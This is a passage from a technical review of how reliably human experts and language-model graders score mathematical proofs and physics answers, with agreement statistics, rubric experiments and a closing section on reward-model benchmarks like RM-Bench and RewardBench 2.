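The last column shows why percentages for different scales are hard to compare. Agreement within one point is far easier to reach on a four-grade scale than on an eight-grade one, so the 89.6% for *IMProofBench* is less impressive than the 85% above it. In the set with errors planted by hand, the two annotators reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, only a little above the 0.70 that Ospanov and colleagues treat as the minimum for an acceptable automated grader.

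### What the disagreements are about

The graders for *IMProofBench* also answered eight yes/no questions about each answer. Leaving out cases where either grader was unsure, pairs of graders agreed at these rates:

| Question about the answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does it show understanding of the problem? | 81.5% |
| Does it make useful progress? | 75.9% |
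| Does it contain invented facts? | 74.4% |
| Does it contain a conceptual error? | 74.0% |
| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Does it show mathematical insight? | 68.9% |
| Does it contain incorrect logic? | 66.7% |

Graders agreed much more about whether an answer was right than about what was wrong with it. Some of the disagreement arose because a second grader rejected a solution without realising that a result it cited exists and applies. The benchmark's official grades are probably more reliable than these figures suggest, because they come from the mathematicians who wrote the questions.

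Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied teaching assistants on an undergraduate computer science course. One of three graduate assistants and one of three undergraduate assistants marked each of 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem. The two markers chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solution in 86.7% of cases, but agreement ranged from 70% on the fourth part to 100% on the second. Disagreements often arose because one marker had missed an error.

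The automated grader in the same study, built on OpenAI's older o3-mini model, agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time. It often found the same mistakes as the assistants but rated them as more serious. It also penalised skipped steps that the course allowed, and sometimes approaches that differed from the instructor's. The human graders mostly made detection errors, while the model mostly made severity errors. On the last part of the problem, the graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed 93.3% of the time, but the model agreed with each group only 33.3% of the time, a gap too large to be explained by ambiguity in the students' work.

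### Why the biology experts agreed more

In Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' biology study, agreement between the two experts did not clearly drop for mid-range answers. Even at the level where they agreed least on the smoking question, they agreed on 93% of the criteria.

The rubric is one likely reason for this agreement. For each criterion, the experts checked whether an answer contained a particular element of the explanation, so neither had to decide how many points to deduct for a flaw. A yes/no format is not enough to produce such agreement, since *IMProofBench* also used a yes/no question about incorrect logic. The biology criteria were much more specific than that question.

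Preparation may have helped too, since the second biology expert already knew the rubric. Ma and colleagues had their five experts practise together and agree on rules for unusual cases before the main grading. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, four experts first graded about 300 proofs, and the organisers used their questions and disagreements to improve the instructions. Such preparation should reduce disagreements about severity more than disagreements caused by overlooked errors, which were the main problem in *The Open Proof Corpus*.

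Finally, short answers are easier to mark than proofs. In Sidali and colleagues' study, doctors grading short medical answers reached kappas of at least 0.90. A proof can fail because of a single line, and finding that line gets harder as the proof gets longer. In Nader and colleagues' study, one model's proofs averaged almost 4,000 words with the plain prompt and 7,600 with a prompt to reason step by step. The experts said they had trouble finding the main argument.

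The biology and proof studies differ in rubric, preparation and subject, so comparing them cannot show how much each matters. The agreement figures for proofs also pool work of every quality, so they can't be used to tell whether experts disagree more in the middle of the scale. The little evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In Habibullah and colleagues' exam study, the human graders disagreed more on low scores. A better test would be to have the same experts grade the same proofs twice, some months apart, once with a single overall score and once with specific criteria, and to compare how much they disagree at each quality level.

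Specific criteria may raise agreement without making the grades more accurate, because two experts who closely follow a faulty rubric will agree on the wrong score. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a rubric for each problem, and their experts judged about 85% of the rubrics to be reasonable and of high quality. They told the experts to treat the rubric as a guide and give credit for valid alternative methods, which probably lowers agreement somewhat but lets them grade unusual proofs more fairly.

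### How human errors limit measured accuracy

Suppose each expert gives the wrong verdict on a proof with probability $p$, independently of other experts. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

Agreement of 90.4% implies that $p$ is about 5%, which is the estimate in *The Open Proof Corpus*. If that estimate is right, an automated grader that made no mistakes would match a single expert's verdicts only about 95% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdicts 90.8% of the time, about as often as a second expert would and about four points less than a perfect grader would.

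This calculation assumes that all proofs are equally hard to mark. The next table shows an invented set of 1,000 proofs in which experts make most of their mistakes on near misses.

| | 800 clear proofs | 200 near misses | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an expert's verdict is wrong | 1% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Agreement between two experts | 98% | 60% | 90.4% |
| Agreement between a perfect grader and one expert | 99% | 72% | 93.6% |

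The experts agree on 90.4% of proofs overall, as in *The Open Proof Corpus*, but their average error rate is 6.4%, not 5%. A perfect grader would appear 27 points less accurate on near misses than on clear proofs. Comparing the grader with a second expert at each quality level would avoid this mistake, because the second expert would score even lower than the grader on near misses.

A majority vote helps least where grading errors are most common. With three independent experts, it would cut a 5% error rate to 0.7%, but a 28% error rate only to 19%. Discussion can do better when the problem is an overlooked flaw in the work, since one expert who has found it can point it out to the other two.

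Experts' mistakes may not be independent, either. If both experts miss a well-hidden flaw, they will agree on the wrong verdict, and an automated grader that finds the flaw will appear to have made a false rejection. But a grader that has learned the experts' habits can score above the supposed limit by repeating their mistakes.

When grades are numerical, errors in the human grades set a minimum for an automated grader's measured error. Ospanov and colleagues' two annotators differed by a root-mean-square gap (the square root of the average squared gap) of 1.09 points on the set with errors planted by hand. If the annotators' errors were independent and of the same typical size, each annotator's error was 1.09/√2, or 0.77 points. A perfect grader would then have a measured error of 0.77 points against either annotator.

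### Labels from the judges' own votes

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff reported that language-model judges were 96.5% accurate on average, but only 64.4% accurate on "ambiguous" items. The judges graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Each judge saw a question, Gemini's answer and the reference answer, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". The study compared 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort.

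If at least 90% of the 60 judge designs gave the same verdict on an item, the researchers took that verdict as the right one. This settled 553 items, including 429 on which the judges were unanimous. The researchers decided the other 47 by hand and called them "ambiguous" because fewer than 90% of the judges agreed on them.

The definition creates part of the gap in accuracy. The judges are 100% accurate by definition on the unanimous items, and at least 90% accurate on the other items that their own votes settled. On the ambiguous items, their average accuracy must be below 90%, whichever verdict is right. If nearly all the judges made the same mistake, the study would count them as correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that using the judges' consensus weakens their findings on accuracy. The ambiguous items are also not examples of partially correct work, since the judges only had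 to decide whether an answer matched the reference.

The differences between judges on the ambiguous items are more informative, because people labeled those items. Accuracy ranged from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for gpt-oss 120b, an openly available OpenAI model. Two designs that differed only in the model gave different verdicts on 36.5% of the ambiguous items, compared with 4.1% of all items. Of the errors on ambiguous items, 78% were false acceptances.

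The prompt mainly affected which kind of error the judges made. False acceptances made up 81% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Lower reasoning effort did not significantly change accuracy.

A second experiment in the study did use human ratings throughout. Ten people rated the sentiment of each sentence and fifteen rated its toxicity, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The raters agreed more about sentiment than about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters in which 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. The judges were also closer to the average human rating for sentiment. Their mean absolute error was above half a point in 3% of the judge designs for sentiment, compared with 83% for toxicity.

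### Wrong reference answers

One wrong sign in a reference solution can make correct work look only partially correct. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 250 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that the graders for four physics benchmarks had marked wrong. The model was at fault in only 12 cases.

| Benchmark | Answers reviewed | Faulty question or reference | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
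|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

One question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the two θs are angles between stars. The reference answer was −√2, but the ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The model correctly answered 2 − √2. Most of the graders' own mistakes came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare answers. PHYBench's grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer had the equivalent form √6P/18.

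For the two benchmarks at the top of the table, the researchers selected questions that the model had failed on every one of up to five attempts. This favours questions with faulty references, so the figures do not mean that the model is wrong only 5% of the time when a grader rejects its answer. The researchers also did not review the 252 answers that the graders had accepted, so we cannot tell how many wrong answers passed.

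The reviewers also often disagreed. Two of them reviewed 196 of the 250 cases, and they chose the same cause in 71.4%. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one blamed the question or reference and the other blamed the grader. In the other 22, only one of them blamed the model. They therefore agreed on whether the model was at fault in 89% of cases, partly because so few of the errors were the model's. Since only 12 of the 250 cases ended up as model errors, the third reviewer must have decided against blaming the model in at least ten of the 22. All the reviewers had also seen an AI-written preliminary review, so their judgments were not fully independent.

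The 86 faulty questions are 43% of the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took their questions from the same exam, though not only from physics, so faulty reference answers may have caused some of the disagreement among their judges.

### Telling a grading error from a real ambiguity

When an expert and an automated grader disagree, either of them may have made a mistake, or the rubric may allow both grades. To find out, a second expert should grade the work without seeing either grade. Both experts should write down each flaw and how many points they took off for it. Before they compare notes, someone should check the question and the reference solution.

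If one expert reports a flaw that the other did not, the second can check the step and either accept the flaw or explain why the step is valid. In either case one expert's grade needs correcting, but the work was not ambiguous.

If both experts noticed the flaw but took off different numbers of points, the rubric is probably unclear. The experts should agree on a rule, add it to the rubric and regrade all work with the same kind of flaw. If they cannot agree, it is reasonable to record both grades and accept any automated grade between them.

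Some questions have more than one sensible reading. A UGPhysics question asks whether a lightly damped particle can ever return to equilibrium sooner than a critically damped one, which has just enough damping to prevent oscillation. The reference answer is "no". That is right if "return" means settling without overshooting, but a lightly damped particle can reach the equilibrium position sooner and pass through it. Experts should label such cases "uncertain", and the study should report the grader's accuracy with and without them. Only removing them could leave out much of the partially correct work and make the grader look better than it is.

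The graders' original, independent grades are worth keeping after the discussion because they are the only fair measure of how well a second expert would have done. Graders can also come to agree during discussion because one of them is more senior or more stubborn.

Experts should also recheck some of the work on which they and the automated grader agreed. If they recheck only the disagreements, corrections to their own grades tend to favour the automated grader, and they won't find the flaws that both missed.

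Language models can help experts find errors, but they may also influence the experts' grades. Partway through the grading for *The Open Proof Corpus*, the organisers began showing experts a summary of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini without a verdict. The experts said this made them faster and better at spotting errors. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the summaries had swayed them. The organisers still left the summaries out of experiments in which a judge selected the proofs. Anyone who plans to test a model as a grader should likewise keep its comments away from the people whose grades will serve as the reference.

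## How graders score mathematical proofs

Two experts grading the same olympiad proof from 0 to 7 usually give marks within a point of each other. Automated graders differ more from experts, and their errors vary across studies. In one study, the grader gave weak proofs too many points. In another, the grader scored partially correct proofs too close to either end of the scale. In a third, researchers planted errors in correct proofs, and most models graded them too generously.

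### High scores for weak proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade two sets of proofs written by language models. The first set contained attempts at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. These came from MathArena, a project whose human judges mark models' answers to new contest problems. So many of the attempts had scored 0 that the researchers kept only about one in seven of those. The second set contained Gemini 2.5 Pro's own solutions to 90 problems that had been candidates for the IMO. People marked these solutions on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to grades of 1, 3, 5 and 7.

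In the simplest version of the test, the grader received the problem, the proof and a short description of each grade, but no reference solution or rubric. It overmarked proofs that deserved 0 to 4, often by several points, and did better on those that deserved 5 or more. It almost never gave less than 3. Its mean absolute error on the MathArena proofs was 2.32 points, while giving every proof the average grade would have produced an error of 1.87. The grader would probably have done even worse if all the zeros had been left in, since it overmarked nearly every zero by at least 3 points.

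That comparison makes the grader look useless, which it was not. The published figures make it possible to separate its constant leniency from the rest of its error. Let $b$ be the bias, $s_h$ and $s_g$ the standard deviations of the human and automated scores, and $r$ the correlation between them. The two quantities in the formula for kappa are then

$$G = b^2 + s_h^2 + s_g^2 - 2\,r\,s_h s_g \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\text{chance}} = b^2 + s_h^2 + s_g^2$$

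The grader's root-mean-square error was 2.745, so $G$ is 7.53, and its kappa of 0.359 makes $G_{\text{chance}}$ about 11.75. With $s_h = 2.42$ and $r = 0.665$, these values give the grader's scores a spread of 1.3 points and a bias of 2.0. The grader put proofs in roughly the right order, but its scores were about two points too high on average and varied only about half as much as the experts' scores. Subtracting two points from every score would cut its root-mean-square error to about 1.8, well below the 2.42 it would get by giving every proof the experts' average score.

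### Adding reference solutions and a rubric

To fix this, Mahdavi and colleagues built RefGrader, a workflow in which the same model grades in five steps:

1. **Group the known solutions.** The model sorts solutions from an online mathematics forum into groups that take a similar approach.
2. **Find a match.** It picks the group closest to the proof under review.
3. **Analyse the reference.** It breaks the matching solution into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
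4. **Write a rubric.** It divides the 7 points among those steps.
5. **Grade.** It looks for errors in the proof, both directly and by checking for contradictions with the reference solution, and then applies the rubric.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 do not depend on the proof under review, so the model can do them once per problem and reuse the results. The researchers also tried three other kinds of rubric. One gave more points to steps that are harder to think of, another gave points for milestones (intermediate results that the proof establishes), and the third combined the two.

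| Grader | Mean absolute error, MathArena | Kappa, MathArena | Mean absolute error, IMO candidates | Kappa, IMO candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade for every proof | 1.87 | 0 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Proof only | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| With a matching reference solution | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| With reference and basic rubric | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Rubric weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
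| Rubric based on milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Both kinds of rubric combined | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

On the MathArena proofs, most of the gain came with the rubric. The calculation above gives an implied bias of about 2 points without a rubric, whether or not the grader has the reference solution. With the basic rubric, the implied bias falls to about 1 point, and the spread of the scores rises from 1.5 to 2.5 points, close to the experts' 2.4. The rubric may help because it specifies how much progress earns 3 points, which a grader would otherwise have to guess from a description such as "partial progress".

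The workflow helped most with weak proofs. It could tell attempts worth 0 or 1 from better ones, which the simple grader could not do reliably. The extra computation does not seem to explain the gain, because averaging several runs of the simple grader did not consistently help. But even the best version was off by more than a point on average, and the method needs known solutions, which a new research problem does not have.

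### Four labels for eight grades

IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues released in November 2025, is a set of 1,000 proofs with human grades, all attempts by Google's internal models at 30 hard olympiad problems. The benchmark groups the eight possible grades under four labels, and the researchers chose the proofs to make the four groups roughly equal in size. When a grader picks a label, the benchmark converts it back to points.

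| Label | Human grades it covers | Points when a grader picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 7 |
| Almost | 4, 5 or 6 | 6 |
| Partial | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 |

The conversion reflects how olympiad marks usually fall, with most solutions earning either 0 to 2 points or 5 to 7. It also changes some marks, such as a 3, which becomes a 1. A grader that assigned every label correctly would therefore still be off by an average of 3.9% of the scale, or about 0.27 points.

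Luong and colleagues had five models grade proofs, giving them only the problem and the proof. OpenAI's o3 chose the right label most often, 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro least often, at 44.3%. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean absolute error was 2.1 points, or 30.2% of the scale. The version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the IMO chose the right label less often than o3 but had the smallest mean error, 1.3 points, so its wrong labels were, on average, closer to the right ones.

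ProofAutoGrader, from the same study, is a prompt that also contains a reference solution and grading guidelines for the problem. It allows only scores of 7, 6, 1 and 0. Luong and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on proofs by 14 public models. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human experts' averages on an easier set of 30 problems and 0.93 on a harder set of 30.

These correlations are weak evidence of how accurately the grader scores any one proof. If its errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in an average over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. A constant bias does not lower a correlation. ProofAutoGrader may therefore be accurate enough to rank models but not to grade a student's proof.

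Luong and colleagues describe two of the grader's failures in detail. In the first, the task was to prove an inequality about four positive numbers, given that $2(x+y+z+t) \ge xyzt$. The proof combined this condition with a standard inequality, $x+y+z+t \ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$, and concluded that $8\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \ge xyzt$. This doesn't follow, because both inequalities give lower bounds on the same sum and don't show which bound is larger. For example, when $x = 100$ and the other three numbers equal 1, the condition holds but the conclusion is false. The grader accepted this step, although the expert gave the proof 0.

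In the second failure, the grader was too harsh on a geometry proof that used an approach not covered by the reference solution or the guidelines. The proof's key lemma left out a condition, which made it false as written but easy to repair, and the rest of the argument was complete. The human grade was 6, but the grader called the argument fundamentally flawed and gave it 0.

### What an automatic search changed

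*Hyperagents* presents a system that repeatedly rewrites a program, tests the new versions and uses the better ones as starting points for more. The system ran for 200 rounds starting from ProofAutoGrader, and the paper calls the best result BetterGrader. It then tests both graders on all of IMO-GradingBench.

The table covers the proofs that earned at least one point. The group sizes follow from the reported changes in recall, the share of a group labelled correctly. For example, BetterGrader labelled 30 more of the "Almost" proofs correctly, which raised recall by 18.52 percentage points, so the group must have contained 162 proofs.

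| Human grade | Proofs | Grader | Right label | Label too high | Label too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 300 | ProofAutoGrader | 275 | – | 25 |
| 7 | 300 | BetterGrader | 257 | – | 43 |
| 4 to 6 | 162 | ProofAutoGrader | 13 | 98 | 51 |
| 4 to 6 | 162 | BetterGrader | 43 | 70 | 49 |
| 1 to 3 | 238 | ProofAutoGrader | 47 | 54 | 137 |
| 1 to 3 | 238 | BetterGrader | 72 | 60 | 106 |

ProofAutoGrader labeled 60% of the nearly correct proofs "Correct" and 58% of the partial ones "Incorrect". Its scores were too high in the upper half of the scale and too low in the lower half. It gave the top mark of 7 to 275 proofs that deserved it and to at least 98 that did not, so at most 74% of its 7s were right on this mix of proofs.

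The prompt may explain some of the harshness. It allows 6 points only when the flaws are minor, and 1 point only for progress that the guidelines mention. A proof that an expert would give 4, because one substantial part is missing, fits neither description well. However, the prompt does not explain the 98 undeserved 7s, since it reserves 7 for complete and fully rigorous proofs. Some of those proofs may have deserved a 6, and Mahdavi and colleagues note that choosing between 6 and 7 can be a matter of taste. The labels do not show how many deserved a 6 and how many deserved a 4.

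BetterGrader's prompt is much longer. Before it can give 0, the grader must list every milestone in the guidelines and decide whether the proof reaches it. It may give 7 only if the proof has no gaps, even small ones. The prompt also lists the mistakes that an earlier version made most often, and it states how common each score should be: about 35% for 7, 6% for 6, 24% for 1 and 35% for 0.

These changes raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. That benchmark includes the proofs used in the search, so the gain on a separate test set, from 67% to 70%, is a fairer measure. Mean absolute error on the full benchmark barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.175. With BetterGrader, 28 fewer nearly correct proofs wrongly received the top label of 7, but 18 more fully correct proofs did not receive it.

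Giving a grader the expected share of each score is a risky way to improve it. This can help on a benchmark whose mix of proofs stays fixed, but in a strong class, where most proofs are correct, it would encourage the grader to find fault with good work. The 6% figure was a poor fit even for this benchmark, where about 16% of the proofs had grades from 4 to 6.

### Planting errors to match a grade

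Language models tend to write proofs that are either badly wrong or complete, so few of their proofs can be used to test how graders score partially correct work. To build Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues instead started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and matched each part of a solution to a rubric item. They then picked a target grade at random and inserted errors that should lower the score to that grade. An error in a step that later steps rely on took off more points, because the points for those later steps were lost too.

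The resulting 48 solutions contain 71 planted errors: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 calculation slips and 6 incomplete justifications. The errors can be as small as the one in the Problem 5 proof, which Gemini 3 Pro passed sixteen times.

The researchers tested 20 models, most of them both with and without the reference solution and rubric. With this material, no model grading in the ordinary way reached a kappa of 0.70, while the kappa between the two human experts was 0.76. Without it, the best kappa was 0.53. The table shows averages over single grading attempts for some of the models.

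| Model | Kappa with reference and rubric | Bias with reference and rubric | Kappa without | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 0.63 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 0.23 | +2.1 | 0.07 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, better of two settings | 0.61 | +0.3 | 0.46 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, better of two settings | 0.51 | +1.2 | 0.50 | −0.6 |

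With the reference solution and rubric, most of the 20 models were too lenient. On average, GPT-5 gave about 1.0 point too many, Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, and the older GPT-4o 3.1. Without them, all the models in the table were too strict. This may be because the benchmark's altered solutions are close copies of the reference solution, so a model that compares the two finds that nearly everything matches. A model without the reference has to justify each step itself and may treat a step it cannot justify as a gap.

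The reported errors, kappas and correlations imply that the human grades had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so giving every proof the average grade would produce a root-mean-square error of about 2.3. GPT-5's error was 2.1 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 2.5, even though both had a rubric and a model answer. Two leading models of their time were therefore about as far from the experts' grades as a grader who gave every proof the average, although their scores correlated with the experts' to some extent.

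With only 48 solutions, a kappa near 0.65 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.15 either way, so the best models may be closer to the experts, or further from them, than they appear. The stronger evidence is that all the models fell short and many had kappas below 0.5, but these results are not independent because the models all graded the same altered solutions to the same six problems.

To produce more proofs of this kind, Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant the errors and criticise its own work until it rated the result acceptable. Experts who checked 50 of these solutions gave exactly the intended grade on 67% and came within a point on 83%. The researchers then used the 200 synthetic solutions to fine-tune a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. When the model's input included the rubric and reference solution, the training removed most of its leniency, cutting its bias on synthetic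 proofs from +3.2 points to +0.3. Its kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35, but it was still a poor grader. Without the rubric and reference solution, its kappa hardly changed.

### Making the model argue for every grade

MABGrader, the other proposal in the Trojan-Bench study, does not ask for a grade outright. The model first writes the best case it can for each of the eight grades. Then the same model, with a different prompt, acts as a judge and rates how fair one of these grades is, from 1 to 5. It does this 16 times. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a rule from the mathematics of gambling decides which grade to examine next. The name refers to the "multi-armed bandit", the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In round $t$ the method picks the grade $g$ with the largest value of

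$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

where $\hat\mu_g$ is the average rating of that grade so far, $N_g$ is the number of times the judge has rated it, and $c$ is a constant, set here to 0.25. The second term is larger for grades that the judge has rated less often, which stops one lucky rating from deciding the matter.

In the first eight rounds, the judge rates each grade once. Suppose a 7 gets the top rating, 1.0, and a 5 gets the next best, 0.75. In round 9, the judge rates the 7 again. If this second rating is 0.5, the 7's average drops to 0.75, the same as the 5's. In round 10, the second term is 0.38 for the 7, which now has two ratings, and 0.54 for the 5, which has one, so the judge rates the 5 again.

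Ospanov and colleagues compared MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 ordinary grading attempts, which used the prompt from ProofGrader, a grader Ma and colleagues developed.

| Model | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, majority vote | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
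| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.2 | +0.2 |

The reported 26.4% gain in kappa is an average over these four models. The three lenient models improved, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already strict, did not. Perhaps a lenient model benefits from having to argue for a low grade because this forces it to look for flaws. Kimi K2.5 remained inaccurate despite its low bias. Its root-mean-square error with MABGrader was 2.65 points, which is higher than the 2.3-point error from giving every solution the average grade.

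MABGrader's best kappa of 0.66 is below the 0.70 that the researchers treat as a minimum, while RefGrader's difficulty-weighted rubric reached 0.72 on the MathArena proofs. However, their root-mean-square errors were nearly the same, at 2.06 and 1.98 points, and they graded different proofs, so the difference in kappa is not enough to call one acceptable and the other unacceptable.

### Why the studies disagree

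Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs in all three tests. Its mean absolute error was between 1.8 and 2.3 points when given only the proof, and 1.5 to 1.6 points on Trojan-Bench, where it also had a reference solution and rubric. The studies therefore differ more on where on the scale the errors occur than on how large they are.

The prompts are the most likely reason the two graders score weak proofs differently. Under the simple prompt that Mahdavi and colleagues used, "partial progress" earns 3 points and "substantial progress" earns 4, and nearly any serious attempt seems to fit one of those descriptions. Under ProofAutoGrader's prompt, partial progress earns a single point, and only if the guidelines mention it. A proof worth 2 points could easily get 4 from the first grader and 0 from the second, even if both found the same flaws. The RefGrader experiment supports this explanation, because the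 same model gave the same weak proofs lower scores once it had a rubric.

The disagreement about nearly correct proofs is harder to settle. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that models can "reliably flag incorrect (including subtly incorrect) solutions". But ProofAutoGrader graded 98 of 162 nearly correct proofs as fully correct, and most models were lenient on Trojan-Bench.

The pass mark accounts for part of the difference. Mahdavi and colleagues found good separation between passing and failing proofs with a pass mark of 5 points. By that standard, a grader that gives 7 to the Problem 5 proof, which was worth 5, has made no mistake, because both scores pass.

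They also report that their graders could tell proofs worth 6 or 7 from the rest, which the pass mark of 5 does not explain. The mix of proofs matters here. The models had mostly either failed or succeeded, so both sets contained few proofs with grades from 2 to 6. A grader could therefore pass most of the near misses and still have a low false acceptance rate. The other two benchmarks were designed to include more work in the middle of the scale.

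Planted errors may also be harder to notice than natural ones. A model that makes a mistake in its own proof often has to force the later steps to fit, which gives a grader more to notice. In Trojan-Bench, much of the text around the error comes from a correct solution. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the proofs in IMO-GradingBench were models' own attempts and ProofAutoGrader still scored most of the nearly correct ones too high.

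There is therefore good evidence that graders reliably detect clearly incomplete proofs, but only weak evidence that they detect near misses. A direct test would run all these prompts on the same proofs, with many at every grade, and report the scores for each grade separately. It should also include models newer than the DeepSeek-V4 family, from April 2026, which is the newest in the Trojan-Bench study. Later models may well notice more flaws, but if the prompt allows no score between 1 and 6, they will still have to misgrade a proof worth 3 or 4.

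## Reward models and pairs of answers that differ by one error

A reward model's scores are only useful for comparing answers to the same request, so researchers usually test the model on pairs of answers and count how often the better one gets the higher score. The result depends heavily on how much the two answers differ in quality.

### Accuracy and the gap in quality

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The difference between two such errors has variance $2s^2$, so the better answer gets the higher score with probability

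$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where the gap is the difference in true quality and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for $s = 1$. The last column is for a test in which one good answer has to outscore three equally poor ones.

| Gap in quality | Good answer beats one poor answer | Good answer beats three poor answers |
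|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 96% |
| 1 | 76% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |

The same reward model can therefore look excellent on one set of pairs and barely better than guessing on another. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *RM-Bench* that earlier tests often saved money by taking the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, which tends to produce large gaps. If 90% of the pairs in a test have a gap of 3 and 10% have a gap of 0.3, the reward model scores 94% overall, even though it scores only 58% on the close pairs.

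Strong and weak models also write differently, and a reward model may score the style as well as the content. Suppose it adds 1 point for the strong model's style. For a gap of 0.3, its accuracy rises to 82% when the better answer has that style and falls to 31% when the worse answer has it. A test that always takes the better answer from the strong model would measure only the 82% accuracy.

The formula can be too pessimistic about near-identical answers, because the errors in their scores are probably not independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, accuracy at a gap of 0.3 rises from 58% to 75%. But the formula also assumes that the score reflects the flaw. If the reward model misses a flaw, even a serious one, the score may not change. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer that describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration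 of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but the score fell only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

### RM-Bench: the same writer, different styles

To make closer pairs, Liu and colleagues took most of their right and wrong answers from one model, GPT-4o. For general chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect, so those errors occurred naturally. The safety pairs are less closely matched because some of the harmful answers came from a different model.

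GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. The table shows the accuracy of four of the reward models.

| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Average |
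|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 88.4% | 66.5% | 33.1% | 62.7% |

Skywork's model had the best average of nearly 40 reward models, but it and 12 others in the top 20 did worse than chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best on those pairs.

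The gap formula gives a rough idea of how much style mattered. Skywork's 74.7% on answers in the same style implies an average gap of about $0.9s$ between right and wrong answers. Its other two results imply that a more elaborate style raised an answer's score by between $0.8s$ and $1.1s$, about as much as being right did. This estimate treats all the questions as equally hard, but Skywork averaged 95.7% on safety, where one answer refuses and the other complies, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code.

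### RewardBench 2: one right answer among four

In most of *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), the reward model has to give one right answer a higher score than three wrong ones. The benchmark has 1,865 requests, and the way its wrong answers were made varies by subject:

- **Factuality.** Some wrong answers are ordinary model errors, and others come from models with instructions to make subtle factual mistakes. Two language models had to agree on whether each answer was accurate.
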